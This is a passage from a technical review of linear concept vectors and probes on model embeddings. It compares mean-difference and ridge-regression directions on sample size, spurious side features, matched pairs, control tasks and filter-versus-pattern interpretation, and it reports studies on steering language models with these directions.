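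The median c was 3.3 in a GPT-2 model and about 49 in Gemma-2-2B. At those values, ten pairs give a cosine of 0.75 in GPT-2 and 0.17 in Gemma, and reaching 0.95 takes about 63 pairs in GPT-2 and 930 in Gemma. The figure for Gemma is an extrapolation, and a separate pilot put its c at 81. The models do differ, however. When Henry split 250 pairs per concept into halves and computed the mean difference on each, the average cosine between the two mean differences was 0.966 to 0.975 in seven other models, but 0.760 in Gemma.

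Gemma's pairs differ from one another along many more directions, which makes their average noisier. Gemma doesn't encode the concepts more weakly, since a probe fitted on half of the pairs still ranked the other half with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.999. A user can check for this noise in any model by splitting the examples in two, fitting each half separately and taking the cosine between the two results.

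Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a concept vector, summed over its coordinates, falls in proportion to 1/N in the common situation where a user has a fixed set of positives and draws N negatives at random from a large pool. The proof covers logistic regression with a ridge penalty, the mean difference and support vector machines. It assumes that the random examples surround the average positive on all sides and that the fitted vector approaches a limit. The proof doesn't cover ridge regression, but the same rate should apply because the direction ridge regression finds depends only on the class averages and the within-class scatter.

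They confirmed the rate on images, tables, text and image-and-text models, with N between 10 and 300. The mean difference gave the most stable vector for a given amount of computing time.

This result covers only the randomness from the negatives. If the positives are also a random sample, the noise in the mean difference is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋. With 10 positives, this sum is 0.2 for 10 negatives, 0.133 for 30 and 0.11 for 100, and it cannot fall below 0.1 however many negatives are added. Once there are a few times as many negatives as positives, adding a positive reduces the noise much more than adding a negative. A stable vector can still be inaccurate, because its direction may reflect something other than the concept.

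Gao and colleagues tested the stability of probes in three language models on six datasets. They refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random 20% of the training examples each time, and averaged the cosines between the resulting vectors. The median average over the 18 model-dataset combinations was 0.99 for the mean difference, 0.90 for ridge logistic regression with a tuned λ and 0.81 with a preset λ. A heavier penalty would presumably narrow the gap, since it brings ridge directions closer to the mean difference.

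These cosines are higher than they would be for fits on separate examples, because any two of the 20 fits share about 80% of their examples. Two mean differences with that much overlap would have a cosine of about 0.8 even if the labels were meaningless. A cosine of 0.99 in this test corresponds to about 0.95 between two fits of the same size that share no examples.

### Ridge against the mean difference with hundreds of examples

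More examples help estimate the mean difference more precisely, but it still ignores variation within the classes. If (1, 1) were the true difference between the class means in the eight-point example, no number of examples would raise the mean difference above an AUROC of 0.80, while ridge regression with a small λ would approach 0.96.

Gao and colleagues compared accuracy on activations from six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the final probes to 80% of each dataset, so the results show accuracy with many labeled examples rather than a few. The probes again use ridge logistic regression. The table averages results over the six models, with each method using the layer that did best on validation data.

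| Dataset | Mean difference | Ridge logistic, preset λ | Ridge logistic, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (statements about cities) | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| STSA (sentiment of film reviews) | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 86.7% | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| CounterFact (true and false statements) | 79.8% | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 69.9% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| Common (common claims) | 69.9% | 67.1% | 73.4% |
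| Average | 82.7% | 83.6% | 86.6% |

Most of the gain comes from tuning λ. With a preset λ, the probe beat the mean difference by less than a percentage point on average, and on the Common dataset it did worse in all six models. Training error would not have revealed the problem, because in a separate check the training examples were perfectly separable in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset.

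The tuned probe's advantage may also come partly from the cut-off. The mean difference used the unadjusted midpoint between the class averages, and a badly placed cut-off lowers accuracy just as a bad direction does. AUROC would have separated the two effects because it does not depend on the cut-off. The mean difference was much faster to compute, since it needs only two averages, while the tuned probe tried 100 values of λ for every layer. Ridge regression would have avoided much of that computation.

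Henry's comparison covers 17 concepts in six language models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters each. It fits each method to 400 examples, each represented by 2,048 to 2,560 numbers. On 100 held-out examples, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998, linear discriminant analysis 0.997, and the mean difference 0.965. Linear discriminant analysis is the closest of the three to ridge regression because it is based on the Fisher discriminant.

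A few hard cases account for most of that gap. In 54 of the 102 combinations of model and concept, the mean difference already scored at least 0.99, and logistic regression added only 0.002. In the 22 where it scored below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. These 22 were concentrated in four concepts: deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. On the last three, logistic regression did at least as well as on other concepts, so the information was present but the mean difference failed to capture it. The sentences were matched pairs written by language models, which probably made most concepts easier to separate than in ordinary text.

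### Accuracy with tens of examples

Buckmann and Hill measured how accuracy grows as the number of labelled examples increases from ten. Each of their 17 tasks was to sort short texts into two to four classes. They fitted ridge logistic regression, again a proxy for ridge regression here, to Llama 2's activations. For each training size, they drew 50 random training sets and tested the resulting classifiers on a held-out fifth of the data. The training sizes below are totals across all classes.

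| Task | 10 examples | 30 | 100 | 250 | 400 | GPT-4, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headlines | 86% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 72% |
| Spam | 69% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Ironic tweets | 70% | 78% | 82% | 85% | 86% | 73% |
| Hateful tweets | 59% | 63% | 68% | 71% | 72% | 69% |
| Central bank statements (three classes) | 46% | 53% | 58% | 62% | 63% | 67% |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 69% | 75% | 80% | 82% | 83% | 77% |

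Going from 10 to 100 examples added 11 percentage points on average, and going from 100 to 400 added only 3. The task mattered more than the number of examples. Classifiers did better on clickbait with 10 examples than on hateful tweets with 400. On the central bank task, whose annotators followed a detailed guide covering eight topics, they were still at 63% with 400 examples.

The last column shows how GPT-4 did when it answered the question directly. On average, the probe overtook GPT-4 at between 30 and 100 examples, and with enough examples it did better on 13 of the 17 tasks. These GPT-4 results date from late 2023, so they don't show how many examples a probe would need to match a current model. On six tasks, Buckmann and Hill also put up to five examples per class into Llama 2's prompt. This was consistently better than a probe fitted on the same number of examples on only two tasks.

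The study doesn't compare ridge regression with a centroid or mean difference, so it can't show whether ridge regression did better than either at ten examples. Gao and colleagues and Henry make that comparison, but only with far more labels. The case for ridge regression over cosine similarity to a centroid, at between 1 and 50 examples, therefore rests on mathematics and indirect evidence. With one pair, ridge regression's direction is mathematically no better than the mean difference. With more pairs, any gain depends on whether the few examples include the variation that is irrelevant to the concept but affects the scores.

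### Labels for checking the classifier

Checking a classifier can take more labels than fitting it. Buckmann and Hill calculate that if a classifier gets 75% of its test items right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is 36 percentage points wide with 25 test items, 18 points with 100 and 11 points with 250. With ten test items from two equally common classes, it has to get at least eight right before a user can rule out guessing, even at the lenient 10% significance level. Cross-validation lets a user fit and check a classifier with the same labels, but the accuracy estimate is still imprecise if there are few of them.

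Choosing between two classifiers takes even more labelled examples. Suppose ridge regression is really 4 percentage points more accurate than the mean difference, about the average gap that Gao and colleagues found for ridge logistic regression, and that the two disagree on 12% of items. The user would need about 300 labelled test items for that gap to reach two standard errors. Someone with only a few dozen labels usually can't tell from their own data which method is better.

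## How does the choice of examples change what is learned?

A concept classifier learns whatever separates the positives from the negatives, which may not be the concept the user had in mind. Suppose every positive is a complaint to an online shop and every negative is a paragraph from a newspaper. A classifier that detects customer mail fits these examples as well as one that detects complaints. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because both classifiers would fit them too.

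### Random negatives and near misses

With random negatives, such as the newspaper paragraphs, the classifier mostly learns the broad topic. Near misses are negatives that share the topic but lack the concept. For complaints, these include delivery questions, thank-you notes and other customer messages that aren't complaints.

Suppose the first number of an embedding is about 4 for customer mail and 0 for anything else, and the second is about 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise. Both have noise with a variance of 0.25. Complaints then lie around (4, 1), other customer messages around (4, 0) and newspaper paragraphs around (0, 0). With plenty of examples and equal class sizes, the choice of negatives has the following effect:

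| Negatives | Method | Direction | AUROC, complaints against other customer messages | AUROC, complaints against newspaper paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper paragraphs | Either | (4, 1) | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Other customer messages | Either | (0, 1) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Half of each | Mean difference | (2, 1) | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Half of each | Ridge, λ near 0 | (0.22, 1) | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The centroid of the complaints also points along (4, 1), so the newspaper negatives don't improve the direction. Near misses correct the direction, but the resulting classifier ignores topic and so separates complaints from newspaper text less well than it could. A mixture of the two works best, but only with ridge regression. The mixed negatives differ from one another in topic, and ridge regression gives little weight to features that vary within a class. The mean difference only averages the two kinds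 of negative, so half of the topic difference remains.

Developers of search models face the same problem. According to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), most random negatives are so easy that a model learns little from them.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can do without learning the concept. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, they fitted a logistic probe to 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then ran the probe on other pictures without the object and used 50 that it wrongly accepted as the positive examples for a second probe. The second probe's training set therefore contained no pictures of the object. On the real concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probes. High accuracy against random negatives is therefore weak evidence that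 a probe detects horses rather than the fields they stand in.

The two probes' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary probes rely heavily on such cues. Some of this similarity comes from the experiment's design, because the first probe selected the false positives and both probes used the same negatives. Some false positives may also have closely resembled the object, as a donkey resembles a horse.

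### The negatives are an arbitrary choice

Users usually know what should count as a positive example, but they can choose the negatives in many ways. Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept vector as a random quantity whose distribution depends on where the examples come from. For the mean difference, the average vector is μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the true means of the positive and negative populations. Adding examples reduces the random variation around this average but doesn't change the average itself, so negatives from a population with a different mean give a different vector even with unlimited data. In one of their experiments, the negatives for the concept "blue" were random noise.

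Schnoor and colleagues also show that someone could exploit this freedom to manipulate explanations of an image classifier, making a concept appear to count for or against a category as they wish. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much an honest choice of negatives matters. A 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited by Wenkmann and Garreau, found that vectors for the same concept can have a low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets. Sampling noise could explain part of that, since vectors fitted to two sets of 80 examples from the same source had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 in the earlier calculation.

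Some conclusions stay unstable even when the vector is stable. Kim and colleagues test the effect of stripes by counting the zebra pictures for which a small step along the "striped" vector raises the network's zebra score. If stripes had no real effect, the change would be close to zero and its sign would be random. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out that more examples don't fix this. They replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one, and recommend fitting one vector to all the examples instead of splitting them among several vectors and averaging the results. A concept classifier's decisions are unstable in the same way for items whose true score lies at the cut-off.

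### When a side feature comes with the concept

Suppose most of the complaints a user has collected are about deliveries, and most of the other messages are not. Let c be +1 for a complaint and −1 otherwise, and let a be +1 if the message mentions a delivery and −1 otherwise. Each lies on its own axis with noise of variance s, so the embedding is

x = (c + noise, a + noise)

The classes are the same size. ρ is the correlation between c and a in the examples. At ρ = 0.8, c and a agree in 90% of them.

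The side feature a averages ρ among complaints and −ρ among other messages. The mean difference is therefore (2, 2ρ), which gives the side feature ρ times the weight of the concept.

Within a class, c is constant, so the concept axis varies only through noise and has variance s. The side feature still varies, with variance 1 − ρ², so its axis has variance 1 − ρ² + s. Since ridge regression divides each part of the mean difference by its within-class variance plus λ, the weights are proportional to

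1/(s + λ) for the concept, and ρ/(1 − ρ² + s + λ) for the side feature

Dividing the second by the first gives the relative weight of the side feature:

r = ρ(s + λ) / (1 + s + λ − ρ²)

Here λ is the λ of the earlier formulas divided by the number of examples. The next table uses ρ = 0.8 and s = 0.25, and assumes bell-shaped noise. "Items that disagree" are complaints that don't mention a delivery and delivery messages that aren't complaints.

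| Classifier | Relative weight of the side feature | Accuracy on items like the examples | Accuracy on items that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept axis only | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Ridge, λ near 0 | 0.33 | 98.5% | 89.9% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.62 | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Mean difference | 0.80 | 96.0% | 62.3% |

Ridge regression relies on the side feature much less than the mean difference does, but still uses it. On items like the examples, this makes ridge regression more accurate than a classifier that uses only the concept axis. The concept axis is noisy, so it helps to know that a message mentions a delivery, which is evidence of a complaint as long as the correlation lasts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accepts that a probe may sometimes use a merely correlated feature if the correlation also holds where the probe will be used, but warns that embeddings with many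 dimensions contain many accidental correlations.

Choosing λ on held-out examples doesn't remove the reliance. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study ridge regression on inputs with two parts, such as a boat (the concept) and its blue background. They measure reliance by keeping the background, swapping in an unrelated object and checking how closely the score still follows the original label. They prove that, with enough examples per dimension and a concept part that varies equally in all directions, the λ with the lowest error on similar data lies in a range where reliance is above zero and still rising with λ. Lowering λ from that value would reduce reliance but increase error.

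Two of their other results are consistent with the formula for r, although they appear to conflict with it. They prove that reliance is zero on average without a penalty, whereas r is 0.33 in the table. In their model the concept part carries no noise, so the background adds no information about the label. The formula also gives zero when s and λ are both zero and ρ is below 1. They also show that reliance falls back to zero under a very heavy penalty, whereas r rises towards ρ. Their measure falls because all the scores shrink towards zero. The classifier's ranking depends on the relative weights, so a heavy penalty makes it rely more on the background.

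How much a classifier relies on a side feature also depends on how the feature's variance is spread across directions. Bombari and Mondelli took 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks and partly evened out the variance of the backgrounds. The more they evened it out, the less the classifier relied on the background. The ridge penalty shrinks weights least in directions where the pictures vary widely, and a plain blue background occupies a few such directions.

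### A few counterexamples

If the side feature always accompanies the concept, ρ is 1 and the formula gives r = (s + λ)/(s + λ) = 1. Both features get the same weight at every λ, so the classifier can do no better than guess on items that have only one of them. Only new examples can help, because the existing ones don't show which feature the user meant.

Ridge regression needs few disagreeing examples. The table shows the relative weight of the side feature as their share grows, with s = 0.25 and half of them in each class.

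| Share of examples that disagree | ρ | Mean difference | Ridge, λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a set of 40 examples, two in which the side feature doesn't match the label would nearly halve that feature's weight under ridge regression but lower it by only a tenth under the mean difference. With so few examples, chance would add noise to both figures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw a similar contrast between logistic probes and the mean difference. As they raised the number of pictures per class from 10 to 250, the logistic probes kept improving, while the mean difference started well and then levelled off. They attribute this to averaging, which gives a single counterexample little influence. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show a pasture, the one without a pasture barely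 changes the average.

### Balancing and matched pairs

The simplest remedy for a known side feature is to collect equal numbers of all four combinations, for example complaints that mention a delivery, complaints that don't, other messages that do, and other messages that don't. This makes ρ zero. If one combination is scarce, the user can give its examples more weight in the fit, but the vector then depends heavily on those few examples. Balancing doesn't help with a side feature that nobody has noticed.

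Matched pairs control for many side features at once. To make one, the user takes a negative example and changes only what is needed to make it positive. "Where is my parcel?" might become "Where is my parcel? This is the third time it's late, and I've had enough." Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels most of what the two messages share, including features the user never thought of.

Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, used such pairs to score Czech cancer patients' search queries separately for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. For both kinds of urgency, they compared most of the urgent queries with a non-urgent query on the same subject, or with the average of such queries, and took the mean difference. They had no matched pairs for topic sensitivity, and compared 82% of the sensitive queries with the average of all the non-sensitive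 ones.

The subject of a query accounted for 12% of the variance in the medical urgency scores and 22% in the psychological urgency scores, but 81% in the topic sensitivity scores. The topic sensitivity vector had mostly learned to distinguish clinical questions from administrative ones. Its agreement with the oncologists' grades was 0.49, compared with 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of pairing, because topic sensitivity is by definition a property of the subject.

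Pairs remove only the features that stay the same within each pair. Any feature that always changes along with the concept becomes a side feature with ρ = 1. The search logs contained almost no emergencies, so Řeháček and colleagues had a language model write the urgent queries by rewriting real ones. A vector fitted to these pairs could have learned to recognise the model's style. To limit this risk, they told the model to preserve each query's length and tone, and tested the vectors on real queries. The medical urgency vector agreed with the oncologists about as well on real queries as on synthetic ones (0.65 and 0.63), so it had learned more than style.

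Another way to avoid this problem is to have a model write both members of each pair. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For a concept such as ambition, a language model imitated the structure of each template twice, once with the concept and once without. In one pair, the positive text is about wanting a million followers this year, and the negative text is about wanting the followers to see something. The researchers then labelled every text again with a separate prompt and kept only the pairs whose labels still differed. Because both texts in a pair have the same structure and were written by a model, a classifier can't use either feature to tell them apart, though it can still use the choice of words.

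### Adding the classifier's mistakes

A user who doesn't know which side features to worry about can find them by fitting a classifier and looking at what it gets wrong. The user then labels those items and fits the classifier again. *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (2024) traces the idea of hard negatives to bootstrapping, an early training method of this kind that treated misclassified examples as the hard ones.

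Stretcu and colleagues built their image-labelling system around a similar loop. The first near misses came from the users' negative phrases. In each later round, the user rated 100 pictures for which the current classifier's predictions were least certain. Smaller batches gave better classifiers for the same number of labels, but the user had to wait for a new classifier more often.

The complaint example shows why uncertain items are useful. If every complaint in the examples mentions a delivery and no other message does, the classifier weights the two features equally, provided they change the embedding by the same amount. A complaint about a rude employee and a polite question about a parcel then both score close to zero. A search for uncertain items finds them, and labelling them would separate the two features. But if mentioning a delivery changed the embedding twice as much as complaining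 did, it would get twice the weight, and the polite question would wrongly score well above zero. A search for uncertain items could then miss this error, so the user should also read some of the highest-scoring items.

Some of the near misses that a program selects as hard negatives turn out to be unlabelled positives, as *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* notes. A mislabelled example can have a large influence on a ridge fit, so a person should check each near miss before adding it. Adding mostly negatives also changes the class sizes, which shifts the cut-off.

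Users may change their idea of the concept while labelling. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) criticises earlier systems, including Stretcu and colleagues', for assuming that users know exactly what they mean from the start. Someone who sees a sarcastic thank-you note in the fifth round may decide that it counts as a complaint, and then need to revise some earlier labels. Handing the labelling to others doesn't solve this. For the harder concepts in Stretcu and colleagues' study, classifiers trained on the user's labels did better than those trained on crowd workers' labels, even when the crowd had labelled five times as many pictures.

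### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A common check is to shuffle the labels of the training examples, refit the classifier and test it on correctly labelled items. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models chose among three classes with 69 to 91% accuracy. After shuffling, the average fell to 33%, which is chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that this test shows whether accuracy depends on the match between embeddings and labels, rather than only on the balance of the labels or the fitting procedure. The test can't show which feature provides the match, because a classifier that had learned to detect deliveries would also fall to chance.

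Hewitt and Liang introduced a more demanding check, the control task, in 2019. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, and worried that a probe might memorise a label for each word. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

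*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that the embeddings encode the property. That conclusion is too strong if a side feature accompanies the property, because random labels are unrelated to both. Low selectivity is also ambiguous. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was below zero throughout training for two properties of sentence structure. Those properties depend more on context than on the word itself, so memorising random labels for words was easier than predicting the true ones. For several other tasks, the test set contained only word sequences absent from training. The control probe then did worse than a constant guess, and selectivity was higher than the real probe's score.

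A control can instead target one particular side feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes that predict success or failure from a language model's activations at different positions in its written reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks every other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. Someone with a complaint classifier could shuffle the labels separately among messages that mention a delivery and messages that don't. If the real classifier does much better than the control, it must be using something besides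 deliveries, though it may be using deliveries too.

### Testing on items that disagree

The most direct test is to score items in which the concept and the side feature disagree, and it can require few labels. In the confound example at ρ = 0.8, ridge regression with a small λ and the mean difference are 2.5 percentage points apart on ordinary items, but 28 points apart on items where the concept and the side feature disagree. About 30 of these items would usually be enough to detect the 28-point gap, whereas detecting a gap of a few points on ordinary items takes hundreds.

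Sometimes the user has to make these items. Řeháček and colleagues compared two kinds of edit to the same query, one that changed its sensitivity and one that only reworded it. Changing the sensitivity moved the topic sensitivity score 1.9 times as much as rewording did, and in the right direction 78% of the time. So although the vector had mostly learned the subject, it still responded somewhat to sensitivity, the intended concept.

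Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut objects out of their test pictures and pasted them on random backgrounds. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the logistic probes and from 80% to 54% for the mean difference, where guessing would give 50%. The fall probably overstates how much the probes relied on backgrounds, because the pasted pictures may be hard for the network itself to process. Even probes trained with outlines of each object reached no more than 61% on the pasted pictures. The researchers also mapped which parts of a picture raised a probe's score. Probes for "building" often responded to the upper corners, probably because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Looking at the top-scoring pictures exposed such cues less effectively.

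## Does the direction that detects a concept also represent it in the model?

If a vector detects complaints accurately, complaints can be read from the embedding. But even when the detector is nearly perfect, the embedding may not move along this vector when a message becomes a complaint, and the model may not use this direction to produce its output.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter from a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that best recovers a variable from the data. A pattern is the direction in which the data move when that variable changes.

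In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a signal of interest s plus a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers s exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). When s rises by 1, the first reading rises by 1 and the second doesn't change, so the pattern is (1, 0). The filter gives the second sensor as large a weight as the first, although the second contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place. The same can happen in an embedding, for example if one number rises with both complaining and message length and another rises only with length.

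The irrelevant number can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only on the first number. Within each class, the two numbers have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), and its scores correlate with the labels at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first number alone.

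### Why least squares gives a filter

Let Σ be the covariance of the embeddings x, and let y be the label, +1 or −1. Predicting each number in the embedding from the label gives the pattern, while predicting the label from all the numbers together gives the filter:

pattern = Cov(x, y) / Var(y) = Δμ/2

filter = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y), which is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ

The mean difference Δμ is the pattern, up to scale. Least squares gives the filter, and a heavier ridge penalty turns it towards the pattern. The filter and the pattern point the same way when Δμ lies along a principal direction of within-class variation.

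Multiplying the filter by Σ turns it back into the pattern. Haufe and colleagues proposed this conversion, and neuroscientists use it, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. For a ridge vector, the matrix is XᵀX + λI. In the eight-point example at λ = 1, this turns (0.111, 0.944) into (4, 4), which points along the mean difference (1, 1). Multiplying by XᵀX alone gives (3.89, 3.06), which does not. Someone who has the labelled examples can skip the conversion and subtract the centroids.

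The mean difference is an estimate of the pattern, and it can be a poor one when there are few examples. In the eight-point example, the true difference between the classes is only on the second axis, so the true pattern is (0, 1). The mean difference is 45° from it, while the ridge vector is only 7° from it. Ridge regression does well here because the true pattern lies along a principal direction, where filter and pattern coincide. In the two-sensor example, the filter would differ from the pattern even with unlimited examples.

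### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Steering means adding a vector to a language model's activations while it runs, to push its output towards a concept. If the model represented the concept along the direction that detects it best, that direction should also work well for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using the same family of directions as in their detection tests, with the mean difference at the large-λ end.

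At a layer a little before the middle of each model, they replaced the activation h with

h + a‖h‖w

where w is the direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the strength of the push. For truthfulness, they measured how far the push raised the log-probability of a true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured how far the push favoured words such as "great" over words such as "terrible".

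Sadeghi and Becker compared the steering effects of different directions at strengths that caused the same small side effect. Comparing directions at equal strength would be unfair, because a strong push along almost any direction changes the output. The side effect was how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

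The table gives λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. Where it gives a range, the results within that range were too close to tell apart.

| Concept | Model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% |
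| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% |

In all six cases, the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than the directions that detected best. Most of this can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The directions that detect best have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allows a push along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as one along the mean difference. Predictions based on this assumption put the best steering directions in the right region in all six cases, but underestimated the effects in Gemma.

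Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. Steering worked better with directions nearer the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had no effect on truthfulness. The 60 combinations come from only three models and two concepts, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent confirmations.

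The evidence is weaker on exactly which direction steers best. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference when the researchers fitted the directions on longer texts than the ones they steered. When they used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

The gap between detection and steering also depends on the concept. Sadeghi and Becker tested a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a question, by pushing the models towards "unknown" and counting how often they declined to answer. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, the mean difference raised the share of refusals by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best detector raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly worse only in Llama.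 On questions where the models consistently repeated the same wrong answer, even the mean difference added only 2 to 5 points.

In the most striking case, Gemma's mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet pushing along it clearly changed the model's output. A direction can therefore steer a model even if it is almost useless for detection. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that across 36 behaviours within one model, Llama 2 7B, steering was more reliable for those whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the mean difference.

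Successful steering shows that the model responds to a direction, but it does not prove that the model normally uses that direction, because steering can produce activations that ordinary text never does.

### Carrying the two directions to another model

Filters and patterns also transform differently when the embedding space changes. If every embedding x becomes Mx, a movement δ becomes Mδ, but the weights w have to become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores.

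Two language models usually have different numbers of dimensions, so no invertible M connects them. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fitted two maps for each pair of models, one in each direction, by ridge regression on the activations from 12,800 neutral texts. Suppose the matrix R predicts the old model's activations from the new model's. Then

w·h_old ≈ w·(R h_new + constant) = (Rᵀw)·h_new + another constant

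so Rᵀw is the vector to use for detection in the new model. To carry a steering direction over, they multiplied it by the matrix that predicts the new model's activations from the old model's.

The carried detectors kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own detectors. For example, if the new model's own detector has an AUROC of 0.96, the carried one has an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.92. The carried mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the new model's own mean difference. The carried detector kept a larger share than the carried mean difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of concept, old model and new model.

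This comparison makes the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. When separation is measured as the distance between the two groups' average scores relative to their spread, the detectors kept 65 to 79% of it, and they kept the larger share in 9 of the 12 combinations. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment much worse than the neutral texts, which may explain part of the steering loss. Nine combinations were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The results suggest that detectors carry over more reliably, but only for three models.

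The results show more clearly that detection and steering vectors need different maps. Detectors carried into Gemma with the map meant for steering kept at most 17% of their above-chance performance.

### Telling a model what to ignore

A concept vector can also specify what a model should not rely on. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the AI company Goodfire, train classifiers with a penalty on how much the output depends on a chosen direction. They argue in an appendix that this direction should be the mean difference.

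In the two-sensor example, a change in the concept moves x along the pattern (1, 0), so a classifier's output r·x is unaffected by the concept only if r is perpendicular to that pattern. For example, r = (0, 1) outputs d, which contains none of the signal s. Making r perpendicular to the filter (1, −1) doesn't remove the signal. The weights r = (1, 1) are perpendicular to the filter, but their output is s + 2d, which still contains s.

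The same algebra applies to deleting a concept from an embedding. Removing the component along the filter leaves s + 2d, so another classifier could still partly recover the signal s, whereas removing the component along the pattern leaves only d.

It also exposes a weakness in Kim and colleagues' zebra test, because the test steps along a filter. If the network's output were s + 2d, a step along (1, −1) would leave the output unchanged, and the test would wrongly indicate that the concept had no effect.

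Fel and colleagues tested the argument on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine photographs of birds with separate backgrounds. In their version, all 2,066 training pictures showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, so the bird and the background predicted the labels equally well. They estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They then trained a classifier on frozen embeddings with a penalty on that direction, and measured its accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, where it did worst.

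Penalising the mean difference gave an accuracy of about 90% on the worst combination, compared with about 80% for penalising the weights of a logistic probe fitted to the same pictures. The experiments also covered a range of directions similar to the continuum that Jung described. The Fisher discriminant did worst, at 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a small neural network. Accuracy rose quickly as the direction moved from the Fisher discriminant towards the mean difference, stayed roughly level a little beyond it, and then fell as the direction approached the one in which the pictures varied most.

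This supports the argument, although the test covers only one artificial dataset. The penalty may also cause part of the gap between the mean difference and the logistic probe, because its size depends on how much the embeddings vary along the chosen direction. They vary little along a filter, so the filter gets a weaker penalty at the same nominal strength.

### Readable but unused

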